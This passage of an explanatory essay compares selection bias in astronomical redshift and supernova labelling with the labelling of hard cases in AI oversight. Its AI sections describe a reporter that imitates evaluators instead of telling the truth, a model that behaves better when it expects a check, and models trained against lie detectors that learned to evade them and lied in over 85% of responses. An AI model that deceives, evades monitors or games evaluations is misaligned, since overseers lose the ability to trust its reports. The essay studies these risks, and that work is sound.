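In general, let s(x, y) be the probability that a case with features x and true label y gets a trusted label, and let p(y | x) describe all the cases together. Then

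pₛ(y | x) = p(y | x) s(x, y) / Σ p(y′ | x) s(x, y′)

where the sum is over all possible labels y′. If s depends only on x, it cancels and covariate shift holds. If s also depends on y, astronomers could still divide each count by its success rate (54/0.9 = 60 and 12/0.3 = 40), but to know those rates they would need the redshifts of the 34 failures. Even if they knew that every galaxy was at one of these two redshifts, the data would show only that the mean lies between 1.07, if all the failures are at 1.0, and 1.28, if they are all at 1.6.

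Gruen and Brimioulle (2016), in *Selection biases in empirical p(z) methods for weak lensing*, found such differences in real surveys. They sorted 348,601 galaxies into small cells by brightness and colour, and in each cell compared the galaxies that had good spectra with all the galaxies. They used redshifts estimated from images in eight filters for both groups, so errors in those estimates could not explain a difference. When five filters defined the cells, the galaxies with spectra implied a mean redshift of 0.839, while the mean for all the galaxies was 0.880, a gap of 0.041. With four filters, the gap was 0.100. The fifth filter reduces the bias by separating some galaxies that otherwise look alike, but does not remove it. The bias arose partly because some spectra failed and partly because some surveys had chosen their targets with a filter that was not used to define the cells.

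Hartley, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied the failures in *The impact of spectroscopic incompleteness in direct calibration of redshift distributions* by simulating the whole process, including human inspection of the spectra. They generated 75,623 noisy spectra, and eight observers inspected 12,000 of them, estimating each redshift and rating their confidence in it. The team trained a random forest to predict these ratings for the other spectra. They kept the redshifts rated at least 95% certain, weighted them to match the target galaxies' brightness and colours, and compared the resulting mean redshift with the true one.

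The error was at most about 0.02 in the three nearer slices of the survey but about 0.05 in the most distant slice, more than twice the uncertainty of 0.022 that the survey had achieved by another method. Wrong labels did not contribute to these errors, because the team used the true redshift of every galaxy it kept. The simulated spectra were cleaner than real ones, so the bias in a real survey is probably larger.

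Every remedy the team considered has a drawback. Accepting redshifts that observers rated 90% certain would reduce the bias but let in wrong ones. Discarding the kinds of galaxy whose redshifts vary most would remove about two thirds of the most distant slice. Correcting the bias with a simulation would require knowing how many galaxies of each type exist at each redshift, which is more than the astronomers set out to learn.

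It is more practical to keep the failures in the sample and give them less precise labels. *Direct Photometric Redshift Calibration of Weak Lensing Surveys for the DESI DR2* (Fisher, Lange and colleagues, 2026) weights galaxies by the probability that a spectroscopic survey targeted them, whether or not the spectrum succeeded. Where it failed, the paper uses a redshift estimated from images in many filters. In the example above, if these substitute redshifts were too low by 0.03 on average, the mean for all 100 galaxies would be too low by only about 0.01 (0.34 × 0.03).

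The substitutes may also be biased, which is hard to measure without representative spectra, and nobody has those. Fisher and colleagues estimate the bias by comparing two programs that calculate redshifts from the same images. They also found that extra spectra help little if many of them fail to give a secure redshift. Adding an older catalogue increased the number of targeted galaxies, but in the most distant slice of one survey it raised the share of those without a secure redshift from 5% to 35%. The share of galaxies with a redshift from a spectrum hardly changed.

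### Keeping only the questions on which experts agree

A dataset of expert judgements has the same defect if its makers keep only the questions on which the experts agreed. Suppose there are 100 safety arguments that an automated checker can't tell apart, of which 50 are sound and 50 contain a subtle flaw. The experts agree on 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones, and are right about all 50. The dataset's labels are then 80% "sound", so the checker learns to give such arguments a 0.80 probability of being sound, although only 20% of the 50 disputed arguments are.

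Applying Fisher and colleagues' method here would mean keeping the disputed arguments with a provisional label, such as the majority vote. If the majority is right 70% of the time, 7 of the 10 sound arguments and 12 of the 40 flawed ones get the label "sound". The checker then learns a probability of 0.59, much closer to the true 0.50. This is less reliable than the astronomers' version because their substitute label comes from a separate measurement that can succeed where the spectrum fails, whereas a majority of divided experts may have the same blind spots as the minority.

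AI oversight has one advantage over astronomy. A galaxy's colours are compatible with several redshifts, but the full text of a mathematical argument determines whether it is valid. In the formula above, p(y | x) is therefore 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other, so s(x, y) makes no difference. The 100 arguments look alike only because the checker cannot see the flaw, so a more capable checker should show less of this bias. This advantage does not extend to judgements that depend on facts outside the text, such as how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

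### Two rules that fit the same labels

Even if every easy case is labelled correctly, those labels may not determine what a model does on hard ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carrying out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train an additional part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

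Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the answer in the system's own representation of what happened. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Let t(x) be the true answer and b(x) the answer the evaluator would believe. On the labelled scenarios,

t(x) = b(x)

so both reporters have a loss of zero. Multiplying that loss by an importance weight leaves it at zero, and so does calculating it separately within each propensity group. The Ben-David bound offers no reassurance either, because its term D is at least as large as the rate at which the two rules disagree on the target cases.

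Covariate shift may even hold in this situation. If the labels are the evaluators' verdicts, the same rule b(x) produces them for both easy and hard questions. A perfect correction for covariate shift would then give a model that predicts what evaluators would say about a hard question, including their mistakes.

One reply is that training will favour the truthful rule because it is simpler. The direct translator only has to map the system's concepts to ours, while the human simulator has to model how people reason. Christiano and colleagues answer that the mapping may become more complex as the system does. If the system represents the vault in terms of atoms, the rule that turns atoms into "the diamond is in the room" could be more complicated than a model of a human observer. The reply is also weaker for a language model, which has already learned a great deal about what people believe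 from pretraining on human writing.

Predictable mistakes by the evaluators favour the simulator further. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong in ways that a good model of the evaluators could foresee. A truthful reporter that gives its answers a probability of 0.99 has a total logarithmic loss of

9,900 × (−ln 0.99) + 100 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 560

while the simulator's loss could be close to zero. A loss of 560 is equivalent to about 808 bits. If training chose the rule with the best balance of fit and simplicity, it would choose the simulator unless describing it took at least 808 bits more. With a million labels, the margin would be about 80,800 bits. Real training does not follow this principle exactly, but the calculation shows why more labels of the same quality could make the problem worse.

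Another reply is to penalise computation, which might favour the translator. The system has already worked out what happened, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than penalising complexity, but it works only if the training questions are hard enough for the difference in computation to matter.

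*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that use the predicted video to answer, since only the simulator should need it. But if a thief will take the diamond only when nobody can ever notice, a reporter could compute early on that the viewer will see nothing wrong, and answer "not stolen" without using the video.

The most direct way to tell the rules apart is to include cases that would fool an evaluator, labelled by someone who knows what happened. For example, one person could plan the tampering and label the result, while another sees only the video. These labels exclude a reporter that imitates the second person, but not one that imitates the best possible human observer, who would think of every trick a human planner might use but not those that only the AI system could devise.

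Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, so their argument shows that easy labels cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but not that they usually produce a dishonest one. They think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the system already represents may be the most natural solution.

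### Tests with a competing feature

Experiments can partly answer which rule a model follows. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that use only labels for easy cases, or no labels, find the truth when something else is more prominent. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had not been further trained as assistants.

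The easy-label method trained a linear probe on simple statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, then applied it to much harder material. Three other methods started without labels. Bootstrapped prompting repeatedly gives the model examples labelled with its own earlier answers. Contrast-consistent search fits a probe that gives opposite, confident scores to a claim and its denial. The third method uses the main direction in which the model's representations of a claim and its denial differ. The team also trained probes with correct labels for the hard task, to see how well a probe could do.

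In the first test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to an arithmetic word problem. The team added a remark that a professor believed one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Following the professor on 29% of the problems and ignoring the remark on the rest would lower a method's accuracy from 85% to 75%. Choosing between the right answer and the professor's is close to choosing between t(x) and b(x), with the professor's belief in place of the evaluator's.

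The results were worse with real political statements, which had uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method's answers matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for explicitness. Such a method could appear to work if accuracy and political leaning were correlated in the easy cases, then fail on cases where they weren't.

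### Rare failures and questions without an answer

The second challenge is that the unlabelled examples may nearly all belong to one class. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while supposedly doing another task. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it never used the unlabelled sequences.

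Remarkably, labels for number comparisons could help to detect malicious commands, but a flaw may have made the test easier. In 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, at least one command came from a weaker model. A classifier that recognised only the weaker model's commands, and guessed about the other sequences, would have an AUC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79.

Imbalance was not always harmful. On arithmetic solutions, two of the methods without labels did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong than when half were right. They did much worse when every training solution was right, and someone looking for rare failures is more likely to face that situation.

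The third challenge is that some questions have no answer the model could know, so neither "true" nor "false" is the right label. The team mixed arithmetic solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the arithmetic and middling ones to the politics. To measure this, the team calculated how much of the variance in all the scores came from within the arithmetic:

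relative confidence = ½ Var(arithmetic) / Var(all scores)

If every political claim gets the average arithmetic score, the result is 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%. If they have only the same average, a result of 60% means that the political scores are 82% as widely spread as the arithmetic ones. Every method that used only easy labels or no labels had a result below 60%, although some ranked correct arithmetic solutions above incorrect ones with an AUC of more than 0.8. The team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct.

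Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains a single probe on the easy labels and the unlabelled hard cases together, so that the labels can rule out irrelevant features while the hard cases show which features matter in those cases. The other combines up to 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth. One version of this gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Combining many probes avoided the confusion between accuracy and political leaning, but not the one between explicitness and toxicity. Neither remedy worked reliably on all three challenges.

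These results show a risk in the methods more than they measure current AI systems. The models date from 2024 and had to judge each claim without reasoning about it first. The team did not test fine-tuning, which produced many of the successes with easy labels described earlier. A model that can work through an arithmetic problem may rely less on a professor's opinion. But a more capable model can also predict more accurately what its evaluators will believe, so greater capability does not determine which rule a model learns from easy labels.

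### Models that can tell whether someone will check

A supernova gives off the same light whether or not an astronomer plans to take its spectrum, but a language model might behave differently if it can tell that someone will check its answer. Canavan and colleagues' tests do not cover this possibility because they exclude models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know.

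Suppose a model answers 95% of a certain kind of question correctly when it expects a check and 80% when it does not. All the trusted labels come from answers that people checked. If the model expected those checks, its accuracy measured from the labels is 95%, but its accuracy in ordinary use is 80%. Matching questions by difficulty or subject does not correct this error, because the questions can be identical in both situations. A correction would have to include the model's expectation of a check as a feature, but there are no labelled answers from when the model did not expect one.

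For questions that people can check, developers can reduce this risk by sampling at random from ordinary use after the model has answered, so that the model cannot predict which answers they will choose. For questions that nobody can check, the difficulty of the question may itself indicate that the answer will not be checked. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes could predict from a model's internal representation how hard students found a problem, so a model may well have the information to distinguish the two kinds of question.

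## Whether hard cases can be labelled at any price

Active learning helps only if someone can label the cases the classifier selects. Astronomers can use a larger telescope for fainter supernovae, but even the 8-metre telescope that Ishida and colleagues simulated had a limit of magnitude 24. People who oversee AI systems can have experts work longer on a case, send the most suspicious answers to their best reviewers, use tasks whose answers they already know, or have other AI systems help evaluators.

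### Buying more expert time

A longer exposure improves a faint spectrum because random noise averages out. Experts' mistakes also average out if they are independent. Suppose each expert labels 70% of a certain kind of case correctly. A majority vote of five experts would be correct on about 84% of those cases, and a vote of 15 on about 95%. But if all the experts mislabel the same 30%, the majority will be correct on 70%, however many vote.

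If experts are reliable but expensive, a developer has to decide how many of their labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with yes-or-no questions. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one, which came from a small language model and was often wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on cheap labels first and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The accuracies below are averages over three sets of questions.

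| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy | Accuracy if the model chooses which correct labels to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose call small budgets "quantity-dominant", because they buy so few correct labels that the money is better spent on many cheap ones. Large budgets are "quality-dominant", because they buy enough correct labels to train the model almost fully. In the mixed regime between them, cheap labels improve the model up to a limit, and correct labels then improve it further. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels for $120 and 135 correct ones for $135.

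Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but did not do so reliably for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten correct labels. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a developer could obtain ten labels even if each took an expert several weeks.

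However, the experiment assumed that a correct label could always be bought. The questions came from standard tests with answer keys, and Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how closely they resemble tasks that challenge human experts. When experts cannot tell whether a safety argument holds, they cannot reliably supply the correct labels that the experiment priced at $1 each.

Newer studies conflict on whether labels go further when the model chooses what to label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on judgements about which of two responses was better. One selection method favoured prompts on which the model was uncertain, and then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round, though it did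 help to prevent one fragile model from losing its general abilities. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. The results may differ because Oh and colleagues compared their method with random pairs of a model's own latest responses, which are possibly harder to improve on. Oh and colleagues also took their labels from AI judges that answered every query, so their study does not show what happens when some queries have no reliable answer.

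### Sending suspicious answers to reviewers

A budget also goes further if the best reviewers are saved for the answers most likely to need them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested this for deception in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They call the method SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors).

1. Trusted reviewers label a small share of the responses, 5% in the original study, as truthful or deceptive.
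2. A simple classifier learns to predict these labels from the model's internal state. This is the lie detector.
3. The detector scores the other responses. Trusted reviewers judge the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The model trains on the resulting preferences.

The data consist of 65,000 invented situations, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive response is that nothing has. A simple rule simulates the labellers. The cheap labeller prefers a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector has missed it, while the trusted reviewer prefers a flagged lie only 12% of the time.

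In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was similar but noisier for Qwen. The results are promising, although 14% is still one response in seven, and the team could afford only a few runs at the largest size.

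The method became much less efficient when the detector had been trained on different data. The table applies the false positive rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured, with the detector set to catch 90% of lies, to an imaginary batch of 10,000 responses. The batch contains 500 lies, so the detector catches 450.

| Model | Detector's training data | Honest responses flagged | Reviews needed | Reviews per lie caught |
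|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same as the task | 0.3% | 480 | 1.1 |
| Llama | MASK, prompts that put pressure on a model to lie | 3.7% | 800 | 1.8 |
| Llama | Simple true and false facts | 14% | 1,780 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | Same as the task | 1.9% | 630 | 1.4 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 4,540–6,820 | 10–15 |

Checking responses at random would take 20 reviews per lie, so the worst of these detectors saves little reviewing. Detection also got worse when the training text and the responses being judged came from different models. A detector trained on other models' text flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own honest responses at its most sensitive settings.

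The method also rewards any lie that the detector misses. In some of Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the trained model learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of its responses. This did not happen when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

Routing makes better use of reviewers, but does not enable them to judge answers they could not judge before. Sending them such an answer produces no trusted label. A careful reader can recognise every lie in these data, because each one contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

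A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips the review and penalises every flagged response. It did about as well as the full method, with roughly 10 to 20% undetected lies when the detector caught at least 90%. Developers could use this variant on answers that their reviewers can't judge, but the detector's output would replace the human label, and the detector was trained on cases that people could judge. It also detects signs of lying, which may be absent when a model is mistaken.

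### Tasks with known answers

Some very hard cases, such as theorems whose proofs a computer can check, come with a trusted label. A researcher can also plant a subtle error in a sound proof, or a security flaw in a program, and will know it is there even if no reviewer can find it.

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that developers should make more use of hard tasks whose results people can check. They suggest that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as making AI systems safe, but that people are better at checking the protocols, perhaps only because they have worked on cryptography for longer. A developer could train a model on hard tasks in fields like cryptography and rely on its skill carrying over to another field, rather than train it on easy tasks and rely on its skill carrying over to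 hard ones. They expect this kind of generalization to be easier, but say it is far from guaranteed.

But these tasks are another unrepresentative sample. They vary widely in difficulty but include only questions with a definite check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system. Questions about the assumptions have no chance of being labelled this way, so overlap fails for them however many proofs the sample contains. More proofs might help as little as the thousand extra bright supernovae that barely changed the classifier of Ishida and colleagues.

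Planted errors can also differ from the errors a model makes by itself. The lie detectors trained on other models' lies raised many false alarms on a model's own responses, which is some evidence of this. A checker might likewise learn to recognise the style of whoever planted the errors.

Automatic checks can be wrong too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that some problems in a programming benchmark had tests that did not match their instructions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that a model with bad intentions could probably recognise the checkable fields and behave well only in those.

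### Giving evaluators help

Assistance is the closest equivalent to a larger telescope, because it is meant to let people judge cases they could not judge alone. One form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

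Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Another group heard a single AI system argue for an assigned answer, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group, so its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than the other group's or the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

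Keeping only confident verdicts gave more accurate labels. Of all the verdicts from people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right. Of the 28% given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. A developer who kept only these would discard nearly three quarters of the cases, probably including many of the hardest, and a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

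Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler form of assistance, with AI models as the judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer argue for its solution without a critic. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines efficiency and purity:

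F1 = 2 × efficiency × purity ÷ (efficiency + purity)

The critic raised the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. This figure is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judges also did less checking of their own. One of them worked through the solution in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. A critic therefore seems to help only if it knows more than the judge and raises objections the judge can verify. An input that makes a program fail is easy to verify, but an objection to a safety argument may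 be as hard to judge as the argument itself.

Decomposition, which splits a task into parts small enough to judge, has a similar limit. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and an evaluator judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. A sound argument passes all 20 checks with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An argument with one false step passes with probability 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 1.4%. Passing all 20 checks would therefore be a useful label. But if the flaw is an omitted consideration, every step may be true, and checking the steps will not reveal it.

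Other results with people are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate were right 70% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assistance gave people no overall advantage. All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to measure accuracy. It is therefore still unknown whether assistance produces correct labels for questions that no expert can answer.

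### Confident errors and unanswerable questions

Even when someone can supply the labels, a model may select the wrong cases for labelling. Uncertainty sampling misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Suppose that most water birds in the training pictures are on water and most land birds are on land. The classifier learns to use the background, because that is easier than learning the shapes of birds. It then confidently classifies a water bird on land as a land bird, so active learning never selects that picture for labelling and the mistake goes uncorrected. The pictures selected instead may be ones the classifier already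 gets right, so it learns little from them.

Their remedy is to average the uncertainty over all the pictures from one source, such as a camera or a hospital, and request labels for pictures from the most uncertain source. In a test with cancer images from five hospitals, this needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the hospital where the classifier did worst. Ordinary uncertainty sampling needed 370, and random selection never reached 80%. In AI oversight, the sources could be different subjects or groups of users, but averaging would not help if the model were as confident about a whole subject it had misunderstood as about the others.

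Language models make many confident errors. A common way to test for doubt is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applied this test to answers that two models gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for the other, barely better than chance, because the models kept repeating their mistakes. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUC of 0.58 for a version of the test that compares the answers' meaning rather than their wording, while probes of the model's internal state reached 0.77 to 0.92.

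*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested a model on questions that depended on a definition it did not have. The model's stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were wrong (AUC of about 0.64), but a good one once the model had the definition. Confidence was therefore least informative when the model lacked information it needed, which is also when a new label would be most useful.

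Uncertainty sampling also wastes effort on cases that nobody can resolve. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared active learning with random selection on questions about pictures, using five models and four data sets. Active learning did no better, because it kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those requiring them to read text in the picture. When the team removed more of these questions, active learning needed fewer labels. An expert can likewise waste time on questions that have no settled answer, and the model's doubt alone does not show which questions these are.

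### What the same money buys

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to spend on labels. A label for an easy question costs $1, and an expert's attempt to label an answer to a hard question costs $10 whether or not it succeeds. The model has answered 10,000 hard questions, which fall into four groups. The developer does not know the groups or the error rates.

| Group | Questions | Answers that are wrong | Is the model doubtful? | Can experts judge the answer? |
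|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6,000 | 2% | No | Yes |
| Blind spot | 1,000 | 80% | No | Yes |
| Doubtful | 1,500 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Unresolvable | 1,500 | 50% | Yes | No |

Altogether, 2,420 answers are wrong, or 24%. Assume that the model also gets 2% of easy questions wrong. On average, the money buys the following:

| Purchase | Usable labels | Errors found | Errors found in the blind spot |
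|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy labels | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 expert labels, random | 85 | 17 | 8 |
| 100 expert labels, most doubtful answers | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The easy labels measure the error rate on easy questions to within about one percentage point. They may also be enough to show a capable model what the task is, as the experiments on easy-to-hard generalization suggest. But they give no hint that the error rate on hard questions is 12 times as high, and reveal the blind spot only if it affects easy questions too. (They also differ from Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels, which covered the same questions as the expensive ones but were sometimes wrong.)

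Only the random expert labels reveal the blind spot. They also give an error rate of about 20%, with a margin of about eight points, for the questions that experts can judge. Experts could not judge 15 of the 100 sampled questions, so even without sampling error, the rate for all the hard questions could be anywhere from 17 to 32%. A sample of 100 can also miss a smaller blind spot. If the blind spot contained 1% of the questions instead of 10%, there would be a 37% chance of drawing none of them.

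Labelling the questions that the model chooses finds the most errors and yields 50 usable labels for the doubtful group, compared with 15 from the random sample. These labels are the best ones to buy for improving the model on that group. But half the money goes on questions that experts cannot resolve, and the 50% error rate among the usable labels is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Even if training on them corrected every error in the doubtful group, 17% of all the answers would still be wrong, including 920 that the model gives with confidence.

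The developer could instead spend $500 on random labels and the rest on the kinds of question where those labels revealed errors. On average, the random half would include five questions from the blind spot, four of them answered wrongly. If the experts noticed what the wrongly answered questions had in common, they could look for more like them. The developer would then be choosing the second batch based on known errors instead of the model's uncertainty.

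None of these purchases would produce labels for the 1,500 unresolvable questions, and a larger budget would only pay for more failed attempts. Assistance might make some of these questions possible to judge, but the developer would need other evidence that the new labels were right.

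## How errors on unlabelled cases can be noticed

Any of these remedies can fail, so users need a way to detect failure. The standard test of a classifier is cross-validation, which splits the labelled sample into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. This gives a good estimate of the error rate on cases like the labelled ones, but the estimate can be far too low for the target cases. One team in the 2010 supernova challenge found that its apparent error rate of under 10% was really 30%.

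A test on confirmed objects can look perfect for the same reason. In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues (2021) applied a neural network called SuperNNova to 401 supernovae from the survey's five-year search, all of which had spectra. Only three were not type Ia, and the network gave each of them a probability below 0.2 of being Ia. But a network that mistook half of all non-Ia supernovae for type Ia would still get all three right one time in eight. Vincenzi and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because the objects with spectra are mostly bright and clearly measured.

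An obvious correction is to weight the test cases as well as the training cases. Autenrieth and colleagues note that weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased in theory, but only if the labelled sample covers the targets, and that its variance can rise sharply with the number of features. On the corrected supernova data, the 1,102 weighted labels carry about as much information as 59 equally weighted ones, so a measured error rate of 10% would have a margin of about eight percentage points, compared with two if every label counted equally. Only 24 of the labels represent 63% of the targets, and even if the classifier got all 24 right, its error rate on those targets could be as high as 12%. Targets with no labelled counterpart don't count towards the weighted error rate, so the classifier could get all of them wrong without changing it.

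### Groups that should match

Some checks need no target labels. If the propensity scores have worked, the labelled and target cases in a group should have similar features. Statisticians measure how far a feature differs by dividing the difference between the labelled and target averages by the standard deviation. In the supernova data as a whole, labelled and target objects differed by 1.7 standard deviations in brightness and 1.1 in redshift, compared with 0.17 and 0.12 in StratLearn's first group. Averaged over all 102 features, grouping reduced the differences by about 70% in the first group but only about 10% in the second.

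Some features matter more than others for the label, so Autenrieth and colleagues also compared the classifier's predictions for labelled and target objects. In a well-matched group, it should classify about the same share of each as type Ia. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true shares were equal.

| Features used for grouping | Group | Predicted Ia, labelled | Predicted Ia, targets | p-value |
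|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift and brightness | 1 | 45% | 33% | below 0.001 |
| Redshift and brightness | 2 | 82% | 53% | below 0.001 |
| All 102 | 1 | 54% | 56% | 0.28 |
| All 102 | 2 | 23% | 25% | 0.75 |

The check correctly exposed the grouping by redshift and brightness alone. It did so even though the predictions were poor: the classifier called 53% of the targets in the second group type Ia, and the true share was 24%. (A classifier that has memorised its training cases can also produce a difference like this, so the check requires one that has not.)

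A good result is less informative. With 120 labelled objects in the second group, the check would usually miss a real difference of five points. The last three groups, which contain most of the targets, had too few labels for any comparison. The check also cannot detect a difference in the labelling rule, such as the one caused by failed galaxy spectra, because the predictions depend only on the features.

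### Probabilities instead of a cut

Cosmologists can tolerate some undetected errors because they want the relation between distance and redshift, not the type of each supernova. The simplest way to use a classifier is to keep all objects whose probability of being type Ia is above a threshold and treat them as type Ia. Any contaminants that pass then count as much as real type Ia supernovae, and because they are generally fainter, they make distances look too large.

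Kunz, Bassett and Hlozek (2007), in *Bayesian Estimation Applied to Multiple Species*, proposed keeping all the objects and using the probabilities themselves. Their method, BEAMS, allows for both possibilities for each supernova. Let Pⱼ be the probability that supernova j is type Ia, and let θ stand for the cosmological quantities to be measured. Aⱼ(θ) is how probable the supernova's measured distance would be if it were type Ia, and Bⱼ(θ) is how probable it would be otherwise. Then

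probability of θ given the data ∝ prior probability of θ × ∏ [Pⱼ Aⱼ(θ) + (1 − Pⱼ) Bⱼ(θ)]

where the product is over all the supernovae. If astronomers do not know how the contaminants are distributed, they can describe them with a broad bell curve and fit its centre and width from the same data.

The same terms give a revised probability that a supernova is type Ia:

Pⱼ Aⱼ ÷ (Pⱼ Aⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) Bⱼ)

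Suppose type Ia supernovae scatter by 0.15 magnitudes around their expected brightness, while the contaminants are one magnitude fainter on average and scatter by 0.8. If the classifier gives a supernova a 0.90 probability of being type Ia, that probability rises to 0.99 when the supernova is 0.1 magnitudes fainter than expected, but falls to 0.02 when it is 0.6 magnitudes fainter. Astronomers can therefore use the distance measurement to find some of the classifier's mistakes without a spectrum.

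In a simulated test with 1,000 unconfirmed objects and 10 confirmed ones, BEAMS recovered the average for type Ia with an uncertainty of 0.004 magnitudes, and also recovered the average for the contaminants. Kunz and colleagues calculate that 1,000 supernovae with an average probability of 0.8 of being type Ia are about as informative as 800 confirmed ones. On real data, *Photometric Supernova Cosmology with BEAMS and SDSS-II* (2011) reports that using 792 supernovae made the range of allowed cosmological values a third as wide as it was with only the 297 confirmed ones. These results require sound probabilities, which a classifier trained on a biased sample may not provide.

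### How much contamination dark energy can tolerate

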